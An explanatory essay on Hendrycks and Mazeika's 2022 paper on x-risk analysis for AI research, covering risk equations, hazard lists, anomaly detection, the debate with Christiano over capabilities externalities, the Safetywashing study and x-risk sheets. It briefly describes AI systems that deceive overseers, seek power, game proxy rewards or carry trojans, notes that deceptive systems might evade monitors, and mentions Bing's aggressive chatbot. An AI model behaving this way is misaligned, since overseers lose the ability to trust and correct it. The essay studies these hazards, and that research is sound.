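# Hendrycks and Mazeika's "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" and the first year of the Center for AI Safety

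## The paper, its authors and the ideas it took from safety engineering

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) is a guide by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, then doctoral students in machine learning. It explains how researchers can judge whether their work makes an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence more or less likely. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, most plainly through extinction. The guide opens with concepts from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. It then covers how present research can affect future systems, and closes with the balance between safety and general capabilities, meaning a model's broad competence at typical tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika also include a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, that researchers can attach to their papers.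 They use "strong AI" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) interchangeably to mean human-level AI.

### The authors and the sequence of events

In 2022 Hendrycks was in the last year of a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. He had considered a career in proprietary trading, in which he would have given away his earnings, but went into AI to reduce existential risk. By his own account he worked on general capabilities for only one week, to secure his research autonomy, and during it devised the GELU, a mathematical function that many later language models apply to the output of their artificial neurons. He then moved to safety. Mazeika, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had been writing papers with him since at least 2019. Thomas Woodside, a third-year Yale undergraduate who had taken leave to work with Hendrycks, co-wrote the series of posts that came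 out alongside the paper but did not co-author the paper itself.

Hendrycks had published an earlier paper, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", in September 2021 with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. They wrote it for academic machine learning researchers and left out most of the motivation about existential risk because they thought this audience wasn't ready for a full discussion of it. Hendrycks defended the choice of audience in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He wrote that safe systems would need many small improvements in quick succession, which "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers" could not produce by themselves.

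Hendrycks and Woodside supplied the missing motivation in their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They published an introduction and a survey of the machine learning field on 9 May 2022, a post on complex systems on 24 May, one on choosing tractable research on 30 May, and a catalogue of open problems on 10 June. In the introduction they promised a sixth post, with advice on doing research, but the series page lists five. Hendrycks and Mazeika put their paper on the preprint server arXiv on 13 June, as a supplement to the series, and Hendrycks posted a link to it on the Alignment Forum on 2 July. Version 7 of the paper is dated 20 September. In the same year Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs.

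Hendrycks and Woodside base *Pragmatic AI Safety* on three pillars. They believe the machine learning community is unusually good at solving technical problems, so safety researchers should copy its habits, such as breaking a distant goal into small problems with measurable results. They want safety research to avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect. And they think preventing catastrophe depends on incentives, protocols and safety culture as well as technical work. They present their approach as a complement to existing ones, which they consider either too mathematical to make progress on deep learning or too closely tied to building better models.

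### Risk as a product

Safety engineers give narrow meanings to three ordinary words. A hazard is a source of danger. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it. Vulnerability is how easily it harms them once it reaches them. Hendrycks and Mazeika join the three in a notional equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a chemical plant that might leak. The owners can use less dangerous chemicals, which reduces the hazard. They can build far from houses, which reduces exposure, or give the workers protective clothing, which reduces vulnerability. An owner who cannot do without the dangerous chemical can still reduce exposure and vulnerability.

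The formula is notional. Nobody has units for these quantities, and the multiplication sign stands for interaction more than for arithmetic. If the factors were independent, halving each of them would cut the risk to an eighth. That is roughly believable for a gas leak, which doesn't target unprotected workers. But an intelligent adversary looks for whatever weakness remains, so closing nine holes out of ten may leave the risk about where it was.

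Hendrycks and Mazeika answer this by arguing that removing a vulnerability forces attackers to use more resources, which makes attacks rarer and weaker. They extend the point to an AI system that earns its reward by gaming a flawed measure of human values. If gaming the measure becomes hard enough, pursuing the intended goal may become easier. Security engineers already reason this way about attackers with limited resources, and the reasoning is sound in that setting, but it is weaker for a system far more capable than its overseers. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge this, writing that nobody should expect to restrain a system far more intelligent than all others. They conclude that such an imbalance must be prevented, which depends heavily on whether defences can improve as fast as attacks.

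A second version of the equation divides by the ability to cope:

Risk = (Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability) / Ability to cope

Hospitals, evacuation plans and insurers help people recover from a chemical leak, but an existential catastrophe by definition allows no recovery. As the ability to cope goes to zero, the fraction grows without limit. Every existential risk then comes out infinite, so the formula cannot rank one above another. The infinite result is still a fair warning that nearly all the work has to happen before the event, whereas ordinary disaster planning relies heavily on response and repair.

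The equation also sorts technical research into four areas:

- Robustness research lowers vulnerability, by helping systems withstand attacks and rare events.
- Monitoring lowers exposure, because operators who notice a hazard early can step in before it does harm. The search for "trojans" belongs here, meaning hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a secret trigger sets them off.
- Alignment research lowers the hazard that comes from the model itself, for instance by training it to be honest or averse to gaining power.
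- Systemic safety deals with a system's surroundings, for instance by using machine learning to defend computer networks. It has no single term in the equation. A model that thieves have copied is dangerous in their hands however well its makers aligned it.

### Counting in nines

If risk never reaches zero, researchers need some way to credit partial progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow one from the mathematician Terence Tao, who proposed measuring safety in "nines". For a probability of success p, the number of nines is

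k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a gain of less than one percentage point, but it removes nine failures out of ten.

Now let p be the chance that humanity gets through a given year without an existential catastrophe. If p is 99.9%, the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, and the expected wait is 1/(1 − p), or about 1,000 years. If p is 99.99%, the wait is about 10,000 years, so one more nine multiplies the expected lifespan of civilization by ten. The change over a single century is smaller but still large, with the chance of survival rising from about 90% to about 99%.

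These figures assume that catastrophes follow a Poisson process, in which the rate stays constant and past years have no bearing on the next. That is doubtful for AI, because the worry is that systems keep getting more powerful. If the yearly risk instead starts at 0.1% and doubles every decade, the chance that a catastrophe has happened reaches 50% after about 56 years. If the risk starts at 0.01%, this takes about 89 years. The extra nine adds 33 years, which is the time the risk takes to grow tenfold. Under a constant rate, it would have increased the time from roughly 690 years to 6,900.

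So there is still a case for incremental work under the changed assumption, but the payoff is no longer enormous. To keep it that large, researchers would have to keep adding nines of reliability as the systems improve. Hendrycks and Woodside describe the task this way, as continually raising reliability, and they use that description to argue against colleagues who dismiss any safety method that still has errors.

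### Eight speculative hazards

What are the hazards in the AI case? Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight, and call them speculative:

- Weaponization: states or lone actors use AI for cyberattacks, weapons design or the command of nuclear forces.
- Enfeeblement: people hand over so much work that they lose the skills, and the reasons, to run their own affairs.
- Eroded epistemics: personalized disinformation and machine-made persuasion wear down a society's ability to reason together.
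- Proxy misspecification: a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people value, as when a video site maximizes watch time at the cost of its users' wellbeing.
- Value lock-in: a small group builds its own values into powerful systems, and nobody can dislodge them afterwards.
- Emergent functionality: abilities or goals appear that the designers did not foresee, perhaps only after deployment.
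- Deception: a system misleads its overseers because doing so serves its goals.
- Power-seeking: a system gathers power because power helps with almost any goal.

The list is broader than a reader of the alignment literature might expect, because in several of the entries the AI does exactly what its owner wants. Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that even if researchers solved alignment and the superpowers agreed not to build destructive AI, one malicious actor with a copied model could still do great damage.

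The evidence behind the entries is uneven. For deception, the main precedent is a human one: Volkswagen programmed its engines to cut emissions only during tests. For power-seeking, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues as showing that agents have incentives to acquire power. But the theorem describes optimal policies in idealized environments and does not establish what a trained neural network will do. Under weaponization, they wrongly write that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, "has discovered new chemical weapons". The study they cite used a different program, a generator of candidate drug molecules, which proposed toxic compounds on a computer. These flaws do not invalidate the list, which Hendrycks and Mazeika present as things to analyse and not as forecasts, but the citations do not prove that the hazards are real.

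### Why there is no root cause

Suppose a valve fails at the chemical plant because the maintenance crew skipped an inspection. They skipped it because managers had cut the crew, and the managers had cut the crew because a competitor was selling more cheaply. Choosing one of these as the root cause is partly arbitrary, and replacing the valve leaves the other causes in place.

Nancy Leveson, a leading systems safety engineer at MIT, built an approach to accidents around this difficulty. She treats an accident as the product of a whole system of machines, people, rules and pressures, with feedback between them. Hendrycks and Mazeika follow her in considering systemic factors, which are conditions such as safety culture, cost and competition that make accidents more or less likely without directly causing any particular one. Leveson considers safety culture the most important of these factors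 to fix.

For a researcher the consequence is that indirect contributions count. Hendrycks and Woodside think it well-intentioned to ask of every project how it directly reduces a specific risk, but they say the question screens out too much. A new benchmark may prevent no accident and still turn a vague worry into a problem that hundreds of people can work on. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe several such routes:

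- Safety work done early can shape a technology while its design is still open. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. (The report dates from 1984 and concerns aircraft acquisition, so the figure carries over to AI only loosely.)
- Research can make a safety feature cheaper or more effective, so that a future developer weighing costs against benefits is more likely to include it.
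- Methods that are ready when a crisis comes have a chance of adoption that they would not have in quiet times. Here they quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around".

This could let in almost anything, since with enough intermediate steps researchers can claim that nearly any paper helps. Hendrycks and Woodside warn that the less direct the link to existential risk, the more easily a line of research drifts towards unrelated goals. To counter this, they say, people who care about the original aim should keep watch over the field.

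Nobody can test the indirect claims in the usual way either, because an existential catastrophe would leave no one to study it. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore rely on factors that have helped across many other dangerous technologies. That is reasonable, but those industries learned from accidents that left survivors and wreckage to examine. Their lessons should transfer better to AI failures that follow smaller, similar ones than to a failure that comes without warning.

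### Anomaly detection as a worked example

The paper's running example is anomaly detection, the task of identifying inputs or events unlike those a system has encountered before. An image classifier trained on a thousand categories will assign one of them to a picture that belongs to none, often with high confidence, but an anomaly detector should flag the picture. In 2019, Hendrycks and Mazeika, with Thomas Dietterich, proposed training detectors on a large collection of outliers so that the detectors would learn to recognize outliers they had not seen.

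Anomaly detection is a form of monitoring, so in the equation it lowers exposure. A strange input is still just as hazardous, but a system that detects it can pass it to a human or switch to a cautious fallback policy. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that a detector might catch hazards such as deception, trojans, malicious use, proxy gaming and goals that emerge without anyone intending them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also list indirect benefits. The problem is concrete and measurable, which can improve safety culture and help the field understand "unknown unknowns". Researchers took it up several years before 2022, so the methods are more mature than they would otherwise have been and developers gain more from including them. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that in a future crisis, detectors could be simple and reliable enough for regulators to require. They also rate the problem by three standard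 tests for choosing what to work on. They rate its importance, meaning the risk that substantial progress would remove, as high, and its neglectedness and tractability as about the same as those of other safety problems.

Hendrycks and Mazeika ultimately hope for detectors that do far more than flag odd photographs. A mature detector would act as a watchdog that spots rogue AI systems with substantial lead time, and similar detectors would scan hospitals for new biological threats. But a deceptive system, unlike an unfamiliar photograph, might work hard to seem ordinary, so a detector that gains a nine of reliability on photographs has not shown the same gain against deceptive systems. They do say that monitors will have to be robust to adversaries, but in 2022 that was a research goal, and the image benchmarks didn't measure it.

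Another weakness of the benchmarks bothered them more. More accurate classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

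## Whether safety research should avoid raising general capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the problem with a plot of image classifiers, which compares each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with its skill at detecting anomalies. The two rise together along a trend line, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, which puts a model above the line. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* urges safety researchers to look for such methods, because ordinary progress will move models along the line anyway. That progress alone also wouldn't make detection perfect. Extended to perfect accuracy, the trend reaches a detection score of only about 88%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

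### The case for caution

Hendrycks and Mazeika start by observing that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and can better foresee the consequences of its actions, but it is also more useful to an attacker and better at deceiving its overseers. Greater ability doesn't automatically bring good character, in machines or in people. So when a method raises both a model's capabilities and its safety score, the score alone doesn't show whether overall risk has fallen. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the rise in capability a capabilities externality, after the economic term for a side effect on others.

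Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three models, which can be illustrated with made-up scores. Model A scores 60 for safety and 60 for general capabilities, model B scores 70 and 60, and model C scores 70 and 70. B and C look equally good on safety score alone. But if safety normally rises one point for each point of capability, A would have reached C's scores through further ordinary development. B is ten points safer than its capabilities would predict.

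Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and add that it is more cautious to avoid raising capabilities at all. A hypothetical model D that scores 85 for safety and 70 for capabilities is 15 points above the trend. It improves the balance more than B does, but fails the stricter standard because it raises capabilities. Most of the later dispute is about models like D.

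A researcher can check either standard by measuring how much a method improves a safety metric, such as the share of attacks a model withstands, and how it affects a measure of general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. The capabilities measurement is the weaker check, since a method can leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still help somebody build a better model a year later.

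For the same reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika are wary of two popular safety goals. One is teaching models what users prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people favour. People favour more competent summaries and computer programs, so training on their preferences is partly training for competence. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have models learn lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

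The other goal is truthfulness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika split into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs. A calibrated model is right 60% of the time when it says it is 60% sure. An honest model reports the beliefs it holds internally, so a model that believes Toronto is the capital of Canada, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. The whole field already pursues accuracy, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

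Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that the rest of the field will eventually supply the capabilities. But their reply also implies that a safety researcher who advances capabilities a little by accident changes little, since so many others are advancing them. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a forum post from the time of the language model GPT-2, describes safety researchers who already reasoned this way and expected someone else to make the same advance within about six months. Its author mostly agreed, but worried that nobody had examined the question systematically and that researchers might be rationalizing work they wanted to do anyway.

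Hendrycks and Mazeika also question whether a well-meaning laboratory should race ahead of its competitors. They doubt that it could reliably keep a large lead, and think the same resources might reduce more risk if spent on safety research. Another worry is that safety work creates false confidence, which leads companies to deploy models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that the field should guard against this in future, but point out that many companies had no safety research team in 2022.

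### Christiano's reply

In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that capabilities and alignment were "almost the same thing" and that deep learning would solve the safety problems. Paul Christiano, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, criticized these remarks in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, and Hendrycks replied to Christiano.

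Christiano disagreed with Altman because he thought safety depends on how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Reaching that level sooner does not help, because the weaker systems would not have killed anyone. This is close to measuring safety against a trend line. But he thought it would be a mistake to avoid safety work on the grounds that it also improves capabilities. Unreliability keeps machine learning out of many products, so any work that makes real systems more robust, or stops models from confidently stating falsehoods, will make them more valuable. He expected the field to make much of its progress on problems that already exist, and people will pay for solutions to those.

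He offered a comparison. Suppose one project yields 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of capabilities progress, while another yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. A unit is whatever takes a similar amount of labour to discover. The value of a project is then

V = S − X·C

where S is safety progress, C is the capabilities progress that speeds up AI, and X is how much harm a unit of C does relative to the good a unit of S does. The first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first wins whenever X is below 9. Christiano preferred it. Anyone who prefers the second must think that a unit of capabilities progress does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good.

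A literal ratio of safety to capabilities would give a different answer. The second project's ratio is infinite, and would be even if its safety gain were only a thousandth of a unit. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word "ratio" loosely, and a difference like Christiano's expresses their aim better.

Christiano also estimated C. If a tenth of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, he expected them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Over 20 years, that is about ten weeks. Even an extra tenth working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns and progress depends so much on computing power. He called this a rough argument and said the facts of a particular case could overturn it. Another commenter thought they did, because safety researchers had unusually valuable ideas, with human feedback as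 the prime example. Christiano answered that the field overrates clever ideas compared with paying for bigger models. He thought that where people concerned about safety had sped up progress, they had done so mainly by deliberately building a bigger model, as with OpenAI's GPT-3.

### Hendrycks's answer

Hendrycks agreed that the goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities, but he did not want researchers to judge each project by its expected effect on that balance, because they face strong incentives to make models more capable, and competition and motivated reasoning will distort their estimates. He thought a rule of minimizing capability gains leaves less room for self-deception and is one that many researchers can follow. Christiano saw this as applying a moral rule in a case where most of the good arguments for such rules fail. He also complained that he had seen no reasonable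 back-of-the-envelope calculation to support the emphasis on externalities, and Hendrycks did not offer one.

The rule's downside depends on how many good projects it excludes. Hendrycks thought it left plenty, including most work on adversarial robustness, transparency, trojans, anomaly detection and honesty. If those are as useful as the excluded projects, researchers lose little by following the rule, whatever the value of X. Christiano thought the rule would exclude much of the useful work, because solving a problem that people have today makes the product better.

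Hendrycks answered that commercial value is different from general capability. Training an image classifier to resist attacks lowers its ordinary accuracy, so it has no capabilities externality even if a carmaker would pay for the result. That answer is fair for robustness, but his list of general capabilities included helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, which are close to what customers pay for.

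Their views on scale were closer. Christiano was more sympathetic to the view that researchers should not build bigger models early just to study their dangers, since the research can wait until others build them. Some people would go further than Christiano and give certain capabilities work a negative X. The forum post *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that advancing one kind of AI can be rational if it is safer than the kind that would otherwise come first. It illustrates this with probabilities its author calls arbitrary.

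### Did human feedback hasten ChatGPT?

Hendrycks's main example of harm was InstructGPT, language models that an OpenAI alignment team had trained with human feedback. He said this work made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which drew Google into closer competition and brought billions of dollars into the pursuit of AGI. These effects are largely commercial, so the example fits poorly with his distinction between commercial value and capability.

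Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, free to anyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting attention. Altman's interview gives this some support. He said the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months, and that OpenAI had kept urging them to build something conversational before doing so itself. But one commenter thought this earlier model had been trained on InstructGPT's data, in which case the alignment team's work still contributed.

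Christiano (2023) defended his work at greater length on 25 January in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers need to build the basic method before they can study how it fails, that training on examples of good answers works nearly as well as training on human feedback, and that somebody would have developed human feedback training anyway. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

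A commenter under that post estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought the figure far too high until he learned that the commenter was counting total yearly investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of AGI by one to four weeks, while the commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

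These are guesses, but they give an idea of the stakes. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Christiano's range then implies 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points of added risk, and the commenter's implies 0.15 to 0.31. Human feedback would be responsible for only part of that added risk, and the work would have been a mistake only if its safety benefits were smaller than that part. The commenter was even more worried about the number of companies joining the race, which an estimate in weeks only partly reflects.

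The commenter also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was aggressive towards users in early 2023. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without human feedback, and the commenter concluded that the substitutes for human feedback were not good enough for a viable product. If the guess was right, Christiano had underestimated how much human feedback mattered commercially, but human feedback had also fixed a real fault in how models behave.

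### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often a safety score rises just because models become more capable, which none of the above had shown. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the authors, several of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety. They use the title word, which dates from 2022 and is modelled on "greenwashing", to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

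They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. A statistical method called principal component analysis gave them the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capabilities score. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings agree completely and −100% if one reverses the other. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers counted anything under 40% as low. On every benchmark a higher score means a safer model:

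| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
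| GCG | Resists computer-generated prompts that bypass safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general capabilities. More capable models scored better on those benchmarks, which supports Altman's view. But more capable models were also more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

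In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside warned in *Pragmatic AI Safety* against using the Brier score to measure calibration. The score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, and it mixes calibration with accuracy. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in the simplest form of the score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Ren and colleagues later found that ranking language models by Brier score was almost the same as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

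The advice to teach models lasting values instead of user preferences did less well. ETHICS, a benchmark Hendrycks helped create for this purpose, correlated more strongly with capabilities than MT-Bench, which tests the preferences he distrusted. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's expectation that more capable models would understand morality better, but it means that a better ETHICS score is weak evidence of a safety gain.

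The study does not settle the argument with Christiano, though. It shows that more capable models score higher on many safety benchmarks, but not that work on those benchmarks makes models more capable, which would be a capabilities externality. A researcher could improve a model's moral judgement without changing its mathematical ability. Ren and colleagues also left out anomaly detection, trojans and transparency because they lacked well-established benchmarks, and Hendrycks had named all three as areas where researchers could avoid externalities.

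Comparing different models also gives little evidence about methods. The Brier score is a reasonable way to compare two calibration techniques on one model, since accuracy then hardly changes. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect researchers to stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular and creates pressure to report higher scores. They say this has already happened in research on corrupted images, where later work moved away from metrics that had controlled for capabilities.

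Ren and colleagues found that chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users, had a calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, which lack that training. The further training may therefore have made calibration worse. To learn whether some other method improves calibration without making a model more capable, a developer would have to train the same model with and without that method and take both of the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022.

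## X-risk sheets, and whether a questionnaire keeps researchers honest

Those measurements can show whether a method made a model safer without making it more capable, but not how the method would help prevent a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to explain that in writing, using a form called the x-risk sheet in an appendix to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

### What the form covers

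The sheet has 15 items. Eight are about the work's long-term impact, six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for anything else.

Researchers answer seven of the items in prose. They explain how the work reduces existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, and which systemic factors it affects indirectly. They describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They then argue that the work improves safety more than capabilities, and name one way it could nevertheless hasten general capabilities or existential risks. The last item is for clarifications and doubts.

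The other eight items are boxes, and a tick signals a possible weakness. Four of them are about long-term impact:

- Result fragility: researchers tick this box if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, depend heavily on the settings chosen for training, or lack a demonstration on leading tasks or models. Plausible ideas are abundant in deep learning, so Hendrycks and Mazeika give untested ones little weight.
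- Problem difficulty: the box is for tasks at which no practical system could ever do much better than people. If people are already near the ceiling, a future human-level AI will get there too, and today's research may make little difference.
- Human unreliability: the box is for approaches that need hand-crafted features, expert supervision or reliable people. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat those built on human expertise. They also cite Gilb's law, which holds that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable.
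- Competitive pressures: the box is for approaches that cost a lot in intelligence, other capabilities or economic value. Companies in a race are unlikely to adopt such a method unless regulators require it.

The remaining four boxes cover capabilities externalities. Three are for work that advances a standard capabilities task, work that helps with general goals such as reasoning or efficiency, and work whose safety gain comes with a gain in other capabilities. Researchers tick the fourth, which is the least obvious, if general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how good people are at the skill being studied, because AI systems may then acquire that skill as they become more intelligent, without help from safety researchers.

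The box for competitive pressures conflicts with these four, because companies will avoid a method that makes a model less useful, even if it has no capabilities externality, and will readily adopt one that makes a model more useful, which may also speed up AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika set no pass mark, and they state that no single answer decides whether a paper is relevant to existential risk.

### A sheet for adversarial training

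Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sheets as examples, two for their own papers and three for other people's. One is for a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each picture that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered pictures. In symbols, the aim is

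min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the change, ε the limit on its size, θ the network's weights and L the error. E means the average over the training pictures.

The work on pictures is relevant to existential risk because of proxy misspecification, one of the eight hazards. If a powerful AI system earns its reward from a second network that stands in for human values, it will search for that network's mistakes, much as the algorithm searches for pictures that fool a classifier. Adversarial training might leave the second network with fewer flaws to exploit. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that the limits on δ used for pictures may not matter for such a network, but they think the technique could apply to it with a suitable measure of distance.

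That could be hard to find. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a tiny change, so the trainer knows the right answer, but a small change to a plan can turn a good plan into a terrible one, and the trainer may not know which changes would do that.

Hendrycks and Mazeika tick two boxes, problem difficulty and competitive pressures. They don't explain the first tick, but it is probably there because people already recognize slightly altered pictures very well. They tick the second because the method lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures and makes training considerably more expensive. Most image classifiers in use in 2022 did without it, though Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that cheaper versions will be more widely adopted. In the part on capabilities, the same loss of accuracy counts in the method's favour.

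Asked how Madry's paper could hasten capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the paper itself does not, but that other researchers have used adversarial training to improve language models. They consider this a one-off gain and leave the boxes on general tasks and goals blank, partly because the gain was not in the paper. But they count protecting a stand-in for human values as a benefit, even though that was not in the paper either. An even-handed sheet would treat later uses the same way whether they help or harm.

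### The argument under "Safetywashing"

Archived copies of Hendrycks's Alignment Forum post about the paper show no comments. The argument over the sheets took place on LessWrong, a related forum, under Adam Scholl's post *Safetywashing* (1 July 2022). Scholl proposed the word for projects that people misleadingly present as good for alignment, though one commenter remembered hearing it in AI ethics discussions in 2018. Scholl's example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. Scholl expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to misrepresent their projects in a similar way.

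Hendrycks replied that this was why he had introduced x-risk sheets. Researchers who claim to reduce existential risk would have to explain their thinking and collect evidence that they are not just advancing capabilities. He linked to a paper from the day before that included a sheet, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which he and Mazeika had co-written. The team collected 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments and tested language models on some of those whose answers were already known.

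The sheets reminded a commenter called Bird Concept of the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before running a study. Most students did what they wanted anyway and adjusted their answers just before the deadline so that the faculty would let them proceed. Bird Concept quoted the first answer in the forecasting sheet, that better forecasts could settle factual questions for political leaders and so help humanity cope with the turbulence AI creates. The commenter thought researchers could find a story that abstract for most AI papers, whether or not the work helps. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a platform for forecasts about AI, and had stopped after deciding that it didn't really matter for alignment. The commenter mainly feared that sheets would increase safetywashing by pressuring researchers with nothing to say about safety to claim that their work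 helps.

Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks and posted as TW123, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they would exploit blog posts, social influence and vagueness more. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still tell funders that their work was relevant to safety, and change the explanation for each listener. A written answer stays the same for everyone, and a standard form stops researchers from addressing only the points that suit them. He would be a bit worried if every conference required sheets. He wanted them only for papers that claim to be about safety or whose authors want safety funding, and he hoped that reviewers and funders would challenge the answers.

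That hope depends on somebody having time to check the claims. Another commenter, jimrandomh, doubted that safetywashing would fool a smart person who looked closely, but pointed out that few people have time to criticize the strategies of lesser-known AI companies. Absurd claims can therefore go unchallenged, even if they wouldn't convince anyone who examined them.

MathiasKB and Woodside also discussed indirect benefits, which the sheet lists as a separate item. MathiasKB had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, with only a strained idea of how this would lead to safe AI. He had come to distrust projects whose direct effects are unpromising. Woodside answered that indirect effects are often very large, citing a billionaire who funded AI safety research after starting a cryptocurrency exchange. He evidently meant the founder of FTX, which collapsed four months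 after the discussion. Indirect effects can also be large and harmful, but a researcher filling in a sheet has more reason to look for the good ones.

### How the examples hold up

The five sheets in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* are a fairly generous test, since Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the form, chose the papers and had no faculty to satisfy:

| Paper | Boxes ticked | How the work could do harm |
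|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Problem difficulty; competitive pressures | Similar training has improved language models |
| Jiminy Cricket (text adventure games that test moral behaviour) | Problem difficulty | The researchers made it quicker to generate text with GPT-2 |
| Outlier Exposure (training for anomaly detectors) | Correlation with general aptitude | Detectors could entrench totalitarian regimes; the research might improve how models learn |
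| Neural Cleanse (finding and removing trojans) | Human unreliability | Armies might trust AI more and use it in weapons |
| Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power | Competitive pressures | "N/A" |

That is six ticks out of a possible 40. None of them is for result fragility, general tasks, general goals or safety via capabilities.

The last paper contains the theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal policies in idealized environments. The form's wording calls for a tick under result fragility, because the researchers did not demonstrate the result on leading models. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the theorem's assumptions as weak and leave the box blank without comment. They might reply that a theorem needs no such demonstration. The instructions tell researchers to leave a box blank if it does not apply, so a reader can't tell whether a blank means "no weakness" or "not applicable".

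"N/A" is a poor answer to a question meant to make researchers argue against themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika could have written, for instance, that a formal definition of power might help somebody train agents to acquire it. That risk may be tiny, but they mentioned small risks for the other papers.

The Jiminy Cricket sheet is more candid. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the faster text generation contributes to general capabilities research. They still leave the box for general goals blank, although efficiency is one of the goals listed there. They explain that similar tools already existed, so readers can see their reasoning and disagree with it.

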